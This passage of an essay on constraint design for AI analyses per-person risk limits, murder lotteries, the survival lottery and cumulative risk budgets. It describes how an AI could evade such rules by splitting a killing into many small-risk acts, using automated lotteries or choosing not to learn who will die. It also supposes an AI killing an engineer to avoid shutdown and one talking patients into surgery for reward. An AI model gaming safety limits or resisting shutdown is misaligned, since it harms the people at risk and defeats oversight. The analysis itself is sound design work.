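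Steuwer accepts the ex ante view but thinks the usual version puts too much weight on whether anyone can identify the victim. In another of Otsuka's cases, the alternative to Bob losing his leg is a dust cloud over California that will kill the one resident with a certain gene, and nobody knows who that is. On Frick's version, if finding out would be impossible or too burdensome, this case is like the wheel, where 40 million people each have a one-in-40-million chance of death. Steuwer disagrees, because the person with the gene already exists and is certain to die if the government releases the dust. Steuwer therefore thinks that person's complaint should count in full and Bob should lose his leg.

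He calls such a victim doomed and the victim of the wheel luckless. Someone who loses a fair draw can at least be told that they might have won, but the person with the gene never had a chance.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story about a wartime air base in the Pacific, although the writer he takes it from couldn't vouch that it was true. Only one pilot in four survived his missions. The base could have doubled the survival rate by sending half of the planes, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and sparing the other pilots. It rejected the plan, and Steuwer thinks an objection to dooming people best explains why. He thinks the plan would be just as bad if the pilots took off without knowing which planes had been loaded for a one-way trip.

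St. Jules's formula applies to "any particular person", but it doesn't specify whether "the Californian with the gene" counts as one. If the AI can only assess the risk to people identified by name, each person's risk is one in 40 million and the dust is allowed. If it must also assess the risk to whoever fits that description, that person's risk is 100%, and the rule forbids the dust at any p below 1.

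The stricter version would bar the AI from ever giving a large population a vaccine that kills one person in four million because of an undetected gene, even if the vaccine saved thousands of lives. Steuwer's theory allows weighing the doomed person's complaint against those of the people the vaccine would save, but St. Jules's rule doesn't. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the limit to each person by name and require the AI to screen for the gene whenever a cheap test exists.

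### Identified and statistical people

Because the rule checks the risk to each person separately, it is much stricter about a risk to one identified person than about the same total risk spread over a crowd. Many people have a similar preference, and will pay more to rescue a child from a well than to fix a road junction where somebody will probably die next year.

Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, thinks it is often justified to save one person from near-certain death rather than slightly reduce the risk to many others. He imagines a trapped miner who will die without a rescue. The money for the rescue could instead reduce the risk of death for 100 other miners by almost one percentage point each. Either way, the expected number of lives saved is about one. Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner because he thinks chances of survival, like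 pairs of shoes, are worth less the more you already have. On his view, raising somebody's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth more if they would otherwise almost certainly die than if they would probably live.

To illustrate, he lets the moral value of a chance be its square root. Rescuing the trapped miner takes him from 0 to 1 and adds 1 unit of value. If the other miners start with an 80% chance of survival and gain one percentage point each, that adds

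> 100 × (√0.81 − √0.80) ≈ 0.56

so the rescue is better. But if the money could instead raise the chances of ten million miners from 80% to 90%, that would add about 540,000 units, and the trapped miner would have to die.

Stefánsson counts this as an advantage over Frick's account. When you compare claims one at a time, the trapped miner's is always the strongest, no matter how many other people have claims. Frick avoids this result by allowing other moral reasons to outweigh fairness, but he has no principled way to weigh them against it. The philosopher Norman Daniels goes to the other extreme and treats concentrated risk only as a tie-breaker.

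Other philosophers, including Dan Brock, Nir Eyal and Otsuka, think that only the expected number of lives matters. They argue that the life of whoever dies at the junction next year is worth as much as the life of the child in the well. Stefánsson replies that his view also values everyone equally, because the same improvement in a person's chances, from the same starting point, counts the same for anybody. He gives the trapped miner priority only because the miner's chances are so low.

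Eyal has a sharper objection. During the Blitz, you notice a street lamp left on outside a house, which makes the house a target. You could turn the lamp off at considerable sacrifice, but the city is so crowded that the bombs would only hit another house. It seems odd to make that sacrifice merely to move the danger from one family to another. Stefánsson accepts that his view gives you some reason to do so, and admits that many readers will find this counterintuitive.

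His theory agrees with St. Jules's rule in some cases. He compares two vaccines that eliminate the same deadly childhood disease. One will kill a particular child known to have a rare mutation, and the other will kill one child at random. He thinks it is worth paying something extra for the second. If the population is large enough, St. Jules's rule forbids the first vaccine and permits the second.

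But the theory gives little support to a rule that ignores every risk below p. Using Stefánsson's square roots, killing someone who would otherwise certainly survive loses 1 unit. Exposing 10,000 such people to a one-in-10,000 risk loses

> 10,000 × (1 − √0.9999) ≈ 0.50

Spreading the expected death over 10,000 people makes it half as bad, whereas it has no weight under a per-person constraint with p at one in 10,000. Stefánsson also suggests that chances may become more valuable again close to certainty, so going from 99% to 100% matters more than going from 59% to 60%. Most people are almost certain to survive the day, so this would make small risks to them matter more. His argument therefore supports giving extra weight to concentrated risks while also placing some limit on the total risk.

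The same conflict arises in public health, where the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed a tension between saving the greatest number of people and saving those most at risk. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions in many such cases but may never fit all of them. He concludes that it can contribute to an ethics of risk even if it can't provide a complete one.

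### Weighing risks without a threshold

Huemer would give up the threshold. If the certainty of violating someone's rights gives you a reason of weight W against an action, then a probability p of violating them should give you a reason of weight p × W. You can measure W by how much good it would take to outweigh the violation.

Suppose killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves at least 100 lives. A 4% chance that the skier is innocent then requires saving at least four lives, and shooting him saves ten. Shooting both skiers requires saving at least eight lives and saves twenty. The reasons for and against shooting add up in the same way, so if each shot is permitted, shooting both is permitted too.

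This also deals better with the derelict building, because the verdict now depends on what the city wants to build there. On Huemer's view, a one-in-1,000 risk to the night watchman counts as a tenth of a life, which the benefits of a hospital could easily outweigh. A risk of one in 100,000 counts as a thousandth of a life, and a car park has to be worth at least that. The chatbot update with 1,200 expected deaths would have to save 120,000 lives.

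But if W is 100 lives, an AI may kill an innocent person for certain in order to save 101 others. Huemer accepts that extreme enough circumstances can outweigh rights, and he doesn't see what evidence supports an absolute ban. Steuwer also notes that most philosophers who believe in rights would allow violations to prevent a catastrophe. The more serious problem for an AI is that its estimate of the good it will do could be wrong. If it mistakenly believes it is about to save a million lives, Huemer's formula lets it kill thousands of people.

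A designer could combine the two approaches by weighing risks below p against benefits and forbidding risks above it. The AI could then expose the watchman to risk only if the benefits of the car park justified it, and it could never take an action it knew would kill someone, whatever the promised benefit.

### Judging one machine or all of them

Unlike a human driver or rescuer, an AI may also have thousands of copies making the same kind of choice. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf such a machine acts, and calls this the moral proxy problem. If a self-driving car acts on behalf of an individual driver, its designers should treat each decision as that driver would, but if it acts on behalf of a larger group, they should consider the combined effects of all the cars.

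*How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (LSE, 2021), Thoma's own summary of the argument, gives one reason why it matters whether we consider all the cars together or one at a time. Someone considering them together can ask which style of driving would be safest for everybody when the cars interact, while someone considering a single car has to take the others' behaviour as given. Thoma argues that the choice between these perspectives matters even when the machines don't affect one another, as long as there is risk.

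Suppose a rescue drone can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. An operator with one drone might reasonably choose the certain rescue. If a thousand drones face the same choice independently, taking the gamble every time will save about 1,500 people instead of 1,000, and the chance of saving fewer than 1,000 is negligible. According to the abstract of Thoma's talk at the Global Priorities Institute, people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, implies that this inconsistency is irrational but doesn't determine which attitude should change. Regulators therefore have to decide how cautious the machines should be.

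A designer who limits risk per person must still decide which choices to assess together, because grouping choices is different from adding up risks to different people. The designer could assess a whole fleet of cars and still ask only how much it raises each pedestrian's risk. If a million cars each add one in a billion to the same woman's risk of death this year, every car complies with a limit of one in 10,000, but the fleet adds about one in 1,000.

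### Adding consent

If the rule rests on what each person is entitled to object to, it should matter whether that person has agreed to the risk. St. Jules's formula does not account for consent, so an AI surgeon with a limit of one in 1,000 has to refuse to perform an operation with a 1% risk of death, even if the patient wants it.

The simplest fix is to apply the test only to people who have not consented to the risk. A patient's consent then exempts only her. If she needs part of a living donor's liver, the donor faces a separate risk and has to consent to it.

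The designer would still have to define consent. At a minimum, the woman should understand the 1% risk and be free to refuse or change her mind until the surgery starts. An AI that earns a reward for completed operations might learn to talk patients into them, so it would be safer for a human doctor to ask for her consent.

Exempting everyone who consents would let the AI kill anyone who asked it to, and most legal systems don't accept a victim's consent as a defence to murder. The designer could instead set a higher limit for people who consent. A limit of 5% would allow the woman's operation, but it would also stop a dying man from taking a 30% risk on the only treatment that might save him, so medicine might need its own exception.

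An unconscious patient can't agree to anything, so the AI would have to consider what the patient would have agreed to. Steuwer thinks such hypothetical consent matters, but only when it doesn't depend on ignorance. If the risk from the chemical that saves everyone's little finger is truly random, people could know every relevant fact about themselves and still accept it. But if a vaccine kills people with a certain gene, anyone who knew they had the gene would refuse the vaccine.

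He makes a similar point about a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. She doesn't know who has which disease and must give both the same treatment. Each patient might accept a treatment that seemed to offer good odds, but it will help one and harm the other, and the one it harms would refuse it if they knew which disease they had. She shouldn't pretend that their interests agree just because she doesn't know which of them it will harm.

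Hypothetical consent also depends on how much the patient stands to gain, so it brings benefits back into a rule that was supposed to exclude them. Only the patient's own benefits count, though, so the AI still couldn't kill one patient to save five others.

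## Whether the rule stops murder lotteries

A murder lottery complies with the per-person constraint if enough people are in the draw. When an AI kills k people picked at random from N, each person's risk is k/N. The rule permits this as long as k/N is no more than p, so the AI can kill up to

> k = p × N

people. With p at one in a million and a world population of 8.2 billion, that is 8,200 people. They could be strangers in different countries. Or the AI could divide the world into a million groups of 8,200, draw one group and kill everybody in it. Nobody's risk exceeds one in a million either way.

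If p is the highest risk the rule allows for each person, the AI needs at least 1/p candidates to kill one person by lottery. Suppose p is one in a million. In a town of 50,000, killing one resident at random gives each of them a one-in-50,000 risk, which is twenty times the limit. If the AI adds another 950,000 people to the draw, the rule permits the killing, although exactly one person still dies. Lowering p only means the AI needs a longer list. Even a limit of one in a billion would let it kill eight people drawn at random from everyone on Earth, and only a p below about one in 8.2 billion would rule out every such lottery.

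The rule works much better when the AI wants a particular person dead. If an AI wants to kill the engineer who is about to switch it off, it gains nothing by adding a million other people to the lottery, because the engineer would almost certainly survive. A lottery is useful only to an agent that doesn't care which person dies, such as one that needs organs or wants to frighten a government.

### Huemer's three tactics

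Huemer objects to limiting the risk to each individual's rights by describing an attack meant to frighten a government. In his example, Joe is a soldier in a just war, where killing non-combatants violates their rights but killing enemy combatants violates no one's. Joe has three ways to end the war, each of which would save many times more people than it would kill. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He could bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which would kill a million innocent people.

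Suppose the limit is 10%. Shooting the brother exceeds it by a tenth of a percentage point. Each person in the building and each resident of the ten cities has exactly a 10% risk of having their rights violated, so the limit permits both attacks. Yet the expected number of innocent deaths is about 0.1 for the brother, 50 for the building and a million for the city. If Joe can end the war only by shooting the brother or destroying a city, he has to destroy a city.

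St. Jules's formula gives an even stranger result, because it counts deaths whether or not the victims are innocent. The brother is certain to die if Joe shoots him, and so are the people in the building if Joe bombs it. With p at 10%, the formula therefore forbids both attacks and permits only the missile.

A 10% limit on the risk of death an AI may impose on strangers is clearly too high, but a lower limit has the same problem. With p at one in a million, the rule forbids an action that has a two-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but permits an action that is certain to kill 8,200 people chosen at random from the world's population. Huemer's example is therefore good evidence that a limit on each person's risk can't be the only limit on killing, and that such a limit is a poor guide to which of two killings is worse.

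The limit may still be useful if Joe combines it with a cap on expected deaths, which would stop him from destroying the city. But he still couldn't shoot the brother, so the war would go on and many more people would die. An absolutist might accept that. Huemer would instead weigh the risk to innocent people against the lives saved. If each expected innocent death requires saving 100 lives, shooting the brother has to save about ten lives, bombing the building 5,000, and destroying the city 100 million. This ranks the tactics as most people would.

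### A massacre and a small chance of extinction

Killing 8,200 people at random and taking a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone both give each person a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is 8,200 either way. If the victims would otherwise have lived equally long, the loss of average life expectancy is the same too. Only an any-death constraint separates the two. If that limit is one in 10,000, the AI may not kill the 8,200, because somebody is certain to die, but it may take the one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

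Most people would probably rank them the other way round. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the same expected number of people for certain. He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had considered whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical piece of matter that would start a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. One group calculated that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, and described that as a safe bound. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion:

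> 0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

The bound was therefore consistent with up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the collider would clearly never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

He relies on two principles from standard risk analysis. One is that many deaths at once are at least as bad for society as the same number of separate deaths. The other is that a community should be averse to risk, so a gamble is no better than a certain outcome with the same average harm. Together they imply that a two-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. The head of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people on Earth.

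Someone who believes in constraints could also reject Kent's conclusion, because the agent who carries out the massacre is certain to kill, while the agent who takes the gamble will almost certainly kill nobody. That difference might matter a great deal to the agent, but the people at risk have no reason to prefer the gamble. Each of them is equally likely to die either way, and if the gamble goes wrong, their children and friends die as well.

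A per-person constraint with p at one in 10,000 would allow an action with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Another group of physicists at first described a bound of about that size as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. He wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public in this way. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. St. Jules's rule would forbid a test with a three-in-a-million risk if p were one in a million, but permit it if p were one in 10,000.

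Kent wanted far stricter limits. British policy on nuclear waste accepted at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people. He calculated that consistency with this policy required the annual chance of killing everyone to be far below one in 10^15. He then counted the future people who would never be born, whom St. Jules's rule doesn't cover, estimated the loss at 10^17 lives, and lowered the figure to one in 10^22.

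It would be hard to show that anything meets such a limit. The physicists had calculated an upper bound, and Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. But he thought that anyone relying on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were really that high. An AI that did the same might have to abandon many harmless projects because it couldn't prove they met the limit. Kent answered a similar worry by saying that people shouldn't assume strict limits are unworkable until somebody finds specific examples.

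### The survival lottery

Some murder lotteries would make everybody safer. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagines that surgeons have perfected transplants. Y needs a new heart and Z needs new lungs, and killing one healthy man, A, would save them both. Y and Z propose giving everyone a number. Whenever two or more patients were dying for lack of organs and natural deaths hadn't supplied any, a computer would pick a suitable donor at random and doctors would kill them.

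Take a community of 1,000 people in which ten will die this year for want of organs, and nobody knows which ten. If each donor saves two patients, killing five people saves all ten, and each person's risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. The distribution reading of St. Jules's rule permits this at any p, provided that the doctors don't kill donors any sooner than the patients would have died. If the computer picks only from the 990 people who don't need organs, the paired probability is

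> 990/1,000 × 5/990 = 0.5%

so the paired reading forbids the lottery when p is below 0.5%. Running the lottery in a larger community doesn't help, because the number of donors grows with the population.

The AI could still get around the paired reading by testing each draw separately. In a country of 60 million, a draw to save one pair of patients gives each healthy person a risk of about one in 60 million. If p is one in a million, the rule permits this draw on either reading.

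Harris thinks the scheme is surprisingly hard to reject. Doctors who refuse to kill A are letting two people die who are just as innocent as he is. Y and Z say that these doctors merely prefer the lives of the lucky to those of the unlucky. Harris considers the objection that people would live in fear of being picked, and replies that the chance of this might be lower than the chance of dying on the roads, which most people don't live in fear of. He finds the right of self-defence a more promising objection, since many people feel that nobody should have to give up their life for others. But Y and Z have a right of self-defence too, and the lottery would improve everyone's chances of reaching old age.

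Another objection is that the doctors should spare healthy people and use one dying patient's organs to save another. Y and Z answer that this would treat the sick as if their lives were worth less. With x at one month, St. Jules's rule permits the doctors, on both readings, to kill a dying patient for organs if that patient would otherwise have died within days.

Harris suspects that his opponents may have to fall back on a moral intuition that killing A differs from letting Y and Z die. He also wonders whether anyone could be sure that the lottery was safe from unscrupulous computer programmers.

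Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agrees with Harris about killing and letting die, and suggests that a voluntary scheme would answer complaints about rights. But he thinks a lottery would make people careless about their health. Someone who loved rich food could overeat for years and then get a healthier person's heart. Harris would exclude people who had ruined their own organs, but Singer doubts that anybody could identify them, because so many things affect health, from sugar to a stressful job. In a community of 1,000, if carelessness doubled the number of people who needed organs from ten to twenty, doctors would have to kill ten people a year, and the community would be no safer than before the lottery.

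Differences in health also affect whether the distribution reading permits the lottery. Suppose a woman who looks after herself has only a 0.2% chance of needing an organ this year. The lottery replaces that with about a 0.5% chance of being the donor, so her risk of death rises by 0.3 percentage points. If p is one in 10,000, the distribution reading forbids the lottery. It permits the lottery only when the AI knows too little about people's health to tell whose risk would go up.

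### When the AI learns who will die

If the AI picks A and then considers killing him, his risk is nearly 100%, so the rule forbids the killing. An AI that checks each action against the rule only when it takes that action can therefore hold the lottery but can't kill the person it picks.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposes testing plans of this kind stage by stage. People must be able to justify each stage to everyone it affects, given what they know when they reach it. Suikkanen describes the sort of rule that makes such a test necessary, under which researchers would pick a few people at random and force them to take part in painful and dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might accept this rule in advance, because they would probably benefit from the new medicines and would be unlikely to be picked.

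The plan fails Frick's test when the researchers come for a particular conscript, who can now object to a near-certain harm. The survival lottery fails when the surgeon is about to operate on A. A vaccine with a rare fatal side effect can pass, because a nurse never has to inject someone she knows it will kill.

An AI could avoid the forbidden stage by using a machine that picks a victim and kills them in one step. Joe's computer does this when it picks a city and launches the missile. Each resident's risk is 10% before Joe starts the program, and afterwards he has nothing left to do. If p is one in a million, an AI could release a drone programmed to pick one person out of a million and kill that person. Even if the AI could call the drone back after it had picked someone, St. Jules's rule wouldn't require it to, since doing nothing always complies with the rule.

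A designer could treat everything the drone does as the AI's own action, so that the AI would have to pass the test again before the drone attacked. But some lotteries have no later step to test. Suppose the AI slips one poisoned bottle into a shipment of a million bottles of cough medicine. The AI does nothing more after the bottle leaves the warehouse, so testing each stage can't distinguish the shipment from a vaccine that kills one person in a million.

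The AI might also be able to look up who will receive the poisoned bottle. If it does, that customer's risk is nearly 100%, and the rule forbids sending the bottle. If it doesn't look, each customer's risk is one in a million, and the AI may send it. If sending the bottle would serve the AI's goals, the rule therefore gives the AI a reason not to look.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, makes a similar objection to Frick. In Rüger's example, a vaccine against a deadly virus is certain to fail for 1,000 children in a million because of their genes. Researchers have tested every child but lose the results. On Frick's view, losing the results weakens the strongest complaint against the vaccine, from one based on certain death to one based on a 0.1% risk of death. Rüger thinks this can't matter, because the same children would die whether or not the results were lost.

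In another of his examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he fires. If he fires at the one box with ordinary glass, he kills the person inside. If he fires at the other 25, their thicker glass stops the bullets but shatters, disfiguring the hostages inside and leaving each with a wellbeing of 9.5 out of 10. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists think you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage can expect a wellbeing of about 9.6 if the villain kills one person and about 9.5 if he disfigures 25. On Frick's view, you should then let the villain kill. St. Jules's rule permits either choice, even when you can see Zeta, because the villain will kill all 26 hostages if you do nothing.

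St. Jules's rule could include Frick's clause, which excuses ignorance only where finding out would be too burdensome. The AI would then have to look up the order, since that takes almost no effort, and the clause could also forbid it from deleting the records first. Steuwer would discount complaints only for objective risk, so the customer whose parcel holds the poisoned bottle has a full complaint even if the AI doesn't know who that customer is.

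Steuwer's view would still permit a device that used real physical chance to pick its victims. Rüger doubts that such chance exists. If it doesn't, everyone an action will kill is certain from the start to die from it, so a limit based on objective risk would forbid any vaccine that was going to kill even one person.

Ignorance sometimes seems less sinister. A blog post, *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, describes a case from a paper by Kowalczyk. Three people are in closed suitcases, one above a track and two on it. You can save the two on the track by pushing the other suitcase off, which kills the person inside. Nobody knows who is where, so pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, and all three would want you to push. The distribution reading permits pushing at any p, while the paired reading forbids it at any p below one third.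 If you open the top suitcase and see who is inside, both readings forbid pushing it, so the three people would prefer you to leave it closed.

An agent with an absolute duty not to kill can also have a reason of its own to avoid finding out whether an act would kill. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, imagines Ronnie aiming a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do no harm. If the rule allows a 1% risk of killing, Ronnie may pull the trigger, and he should if enough lives depend on it. But if he checked first and found that the loaded chamber was next, the rule would forbid him to pull the trigger, and the many others would die.

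Now suppose he can check the chamber first. If it is loaded, he may not kill Amber, and if it is empty, he has no reason to frighten her. He would put the gun down either way, so many people could die because he checked. Barrington uses the case to show that absolutists violate the sure-thing principle, the principle that if you should do something however an uncertain fact turns out, you should also do it before you know. He thinks absolutists can accept violating it. But the case also means that a designer can't rely on an AI with a risk limit to look for information that would trigger the limit, and may have to require it to look.

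### Repairs and their costs

St. Jules's suggestion of a separate limit on an earlier death for "a random person" could mean two things. If he meant the risk to one person picked at random from the population, that risk is the average of everyone's risks. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so an AI that keeps each person's risk below p already keeps the average below p. The extra limit does nothing unless it is much lower than p. At one in 100 billion, it would cap expected deaths worldwide at 0.082. If he meant the chance that at least one person dies earlier, he was proposing an any-death constraint.

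His limit on average life expectancy would stop the killing of 8,200 people at random. If they each had 40 years left, their deaths would lower the world's average by about 21 minutes, which a one-second limit would forbid. But it can't stop a survival lottery that lengthens people's lives on average.

A cap on expected deaths works better against ordinary lotteries, because adding names to the draw doesn't reduce the number of people who die. With a cap of one expected death, the AI couldn't kill 8,200 people or take a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

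The survival lottery is harder to stop with a cap. The cap would have to leave out the patients saved and use the paired reading, because on the distribution reading nobody's risk rises and the total is zero. But a cap that used the paired reading would also forbid many everyday actions that only change who dies on the roads.

Under Barrington's rule, the agent adds up expected violations before deciding whether they are small enough to ignore. For each option, it works out how many people it expects to kill and rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some number n. It chooses the option with the lowest rounded total and breaks ties by expected value. If n is 0.02, for example, all totals below 0.01 round to zero, so the agent chooses among those options by expected value.

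He prefers this to ignoring every small probability, which would treat a tiny risk of killing one person like the same risk of killing a billion. Under his rule, a one-in-a-million risk to one person rounds to zero, but the same risk to a billion people adds up to 1,000 expected deaths. Killing one person picked from a million counts as one expected death, so entering more people in a murder lottery can't make it satisfy the rule.

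His rule can also rank options that all break the constraint. With n at 0.02, Joe's tactics round to 0.1, 50 and one million innocent deaths, so if Joe had to choose one, he would shoot the brother. If two options round to the same total, the agent can choose the more useful one, even if it is slightly riskier.

Choosing n is difficult. If n is small enough to keep each pedestrian's risk below one in 10,000, the total for everyone the action affects must also be below that, so a system with a billion users could do very little. If n is one, any total below a half rounds to zero, and the AI may take a 49% risk of killing somebody whenever that has the highest expected value. Barrington lets n vary with the context and calls his version a simplified proof of concept. A designer could instead keep St. Jules's limit for each person and set a looser one for the total. Barrington also assumes that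 a trip to the supermarket has a total close to zero, which is true only if the agent ignores deaths from butterfly effects.

An any-death limit of one in 10,000 would forbid any lottery that is certain to kill, including the survival lottery. But it would also forbid a vaccine that saves thousands of people and kills ten out of 40 million. And an AI could satisfy the limit by concentrating the deaths in one unlikely event. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing 82 million people picked at random meets the limit and keeps each person's risk at one in a million, yet it has the same 8,200 expected deaths as the massacre.

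A ban on intended killing would deal with the survival lottery more directly. *Hanink on the Survival Lottery* (Harris, 1978) quotes J. G. Hanink's suggestion that Y and Z can't have A killed without seeking his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs. Harris had already considered this kind of objection in his earlier paper, where Y and Z reply that they only want a couple of A's organs. They would be delighted if artificial ones worked just as well, so they say A's death is not part of their plan.

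In Huemer's example, a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering makes a similar excuse. He says he didn't intend to harm innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To rule out both excuses, the ban could cover any plan that depends on doing something to people that the AI expects will kill them, even if the plan doesn't need them to be innocent or to die. This would forbid the survival lottery and Joe's missile, but not vaccines or driving to the supermarket.

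A ban that protected only innocent people would run into the problem of the two skiers again. Banning all intended killing would avoid this, but it would also stop a police robot from shooting a gunman about to murder a crowd. Somebody would also have to find out what the AI intends, which may be harder than measuring the risks it imposes.

Even a perfect ban on intended killing wouldn't stop an AI from running a factory whose fumes kill 8,200 people at random around the world, since the factory would work just as well if nobody breathed the fumes. The AI would also need a cap on expected deaths. Because the ban already forbids the survival lottery, that cap could use the distribution reading, and the AI wouldn't have to stop whenever its actions might change who dies on the roads.

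## Small risks that add up over many actions

A cap on expected deaths stops an AI from killing thousands of strangers with one action. But if the AI applies its limits to one action at a time, it can still kill a person through many actions that each carry a small risk. As St. Jules worded his limits, an action is permissible if its own risk is low enough, whatever the AI has done before.

Suppose a household AI runs the cooker, the heating, the locks and the medicine dispenser for an old man called Tom. It takes 10,000 actions a day, and each gives him an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. With p at one in a million, the rule permits all of them. If each action carries a risk r, the chance that at least one of n actions kills him is

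> 1 − (1 − r)^n

The AI takes 3.65 million actions in a year, so Tom's chance of being killed within the year is

> 1 − 0.999999^3,650,000 ≈ 97.4%

His risk on the first day is about 1%, and he has an even chance of being dead within 70 days.

The formula assumes that the same person bears every risk, that the risk never changes, and that surviving one action doesn't affect the chance of surviving the next. The last assumption, independence, matters most. Suppose Tom has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal allergy to a cleaning spray, and the AI uses the spray all day. If he survives the first use, he doesn't have the allergy, so his risk for the whole year is still one in a million. The total risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, whether or not they are independent (Boole's inequality).

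Tom's risk also depends heavily on r. If r were one in a billion per action, his risk for the year would be under 0.4%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same kind of model, in which an AI agent has some chance of doing harm at each step and the risk builds up until somebody reviews its work. It warns that past records are a poor guide to that chance, because harmful actions are rare and attackers keep changing their methods.

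Existing safety rules can have the same gap. The US limits the risk of death or serious injury to any member of the public to one in a million for each rocket launch. Someone living beside a pad with 100 launches a year could therefore face an annual risk of nearly one in 10,000, even if every launch met the limit.

The individualist defence of thresholds doesn't cover Tom's case. It permits shooting both skiers because the second shot gives the first skier no further grounds to object, whereas every action by the household AI adds to Tom's risk. Huemer points out that two acts can each impose a risk just below the limit on the same person but together exceed it, so the original paradox returns. He concedes that this may be less troubling, because several acts endanger one person less often than a series of acts endangers different people. That seems right for criminal trials, but less so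 for software that somebody lives with all day.

### Splitting one killing into many acts

An AI that wanted Tom dead could exploit the gap. Barrington imagines replacing one act that is certain to kill with n acts that each have a 1/n probability of killing. He thinks a theory that forbids the single act shouldn't permit every act in the series.

Suppose an AI fires at Tom with a revolver that has a million chambers, one of them loaded, and p is one in 10,000. If the AI spins the cylinder before each shot, every shot has a one-in-a-million risk of killing Tom, so the rule never stops it. After a million shots, there is about a 63% chance that Tom is dead. If the AI doesn't spin the cylinder, each empty chamber raises the risk of the next shot, and the rule stops the AI once fewer than 10,000 chambers are left. There is a 99% chance that Tom dies before then.

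The problem can also arise by accident, because the same activity can count as one action or as many. A self-driving car might send 100 steering commands a second. If an hour's drive through a storm gives the passenger a one-in-1,000 risk of death, a limit of one in 10,000 forbids the drive. But each of the 360,000 commands adds a risk of only about one in 360 million, so a car that checks each command separately against the limit could still make the drive.

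Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes a related objection to ignoring improbable outcomes. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test missiles that each have a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians. They ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he may not fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, killing either 99 people or 101, each with a probability of 0.2%, so she may fire. St. Jules's formula avoids this mistake within a single action, because it counts every way the action might kill a given person. But it doesn't add up the risks of separate actions.

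Barrington suggests making the limit stricter as the agent takes more risk. His rule rounds the expected number of killings, and an agent that had already performed the first act in the series would round to a finer unit. He doesn't specify how fast the limit should tighten. One schedule would let each action use at most half of the remaining allowance. If Tom's allowance is one in 10,000, the first action may impose a risk of up to one in 20,000, the second up to one in 40,000, and so on. The total never exceeds one in 10,000, however many actions follow.

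### A risk budget for each person

A more flexible repair is a risk budget, which limits the total risk that all of the AI's actions together impose on one person. The AI keeps an account for Tom. Before each action, it estimates how much the action would raise his chance of dying earlier and adds this to what it has already spent. It may act only if the total stays within his budget B:

> r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n ≤ B

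If each estimate is right given what the AI knows when it acts, the probability that its actions kill Tom is at most B, even if the risks aren't independent. Suppose B is one in 10,000 a year and the AI takes 10,000 actions a day. If each action had a one-in-a-million risk of killing Tom, the AI would use up the year's budget in 100 actions, or about 14 minutes. To keep acting at that rate all year, it would have to reduce the average risk per action to about one in 36.5 billion.

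The charges should follow the distribution reading. On the paired reading, a single action that reshuffled who dies on the roads could count as a 0.89% risk to Tom, which would use up nearly ninety years' worth of his budget.

Researchers have begun to design accounts like this for other kinds of harm. In *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), software sets a price for each of an AI agent's irreversible actions by comparing it with a fixed safe default, then deducts that price from a reserve. If the remaining reserve can't cover an action, the software chooses a milder one, refers the decision to a higher authority or records a failure.

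Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate a company whose 50 purchasing agents share one account, with a limit of $250,000 on the losses they may risk in a day. In one test, some of the agents try to move $1.5 million by splitting it into small orders. Checks on each order let all of it through. The shared account stops them at $459,000, however finely they split the money. (The account charges only about half the value of an order, because the company can usually recover some of it.)

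The length of the budget period matters too. A budget of one in 10,000 a year allows a total risk of about 0.8% over eighty years, while one in 10,000 a day allows about 3.6% in a single year. An AI could also use all of one year's budget on 31 December and all of the next year's on 1 January. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler spread an attack over three periods, 72% of it got past the account. The AI also has to count a risk against its budget when it acts, not when Tom might die, or a slow poison would use none of this year's budget.

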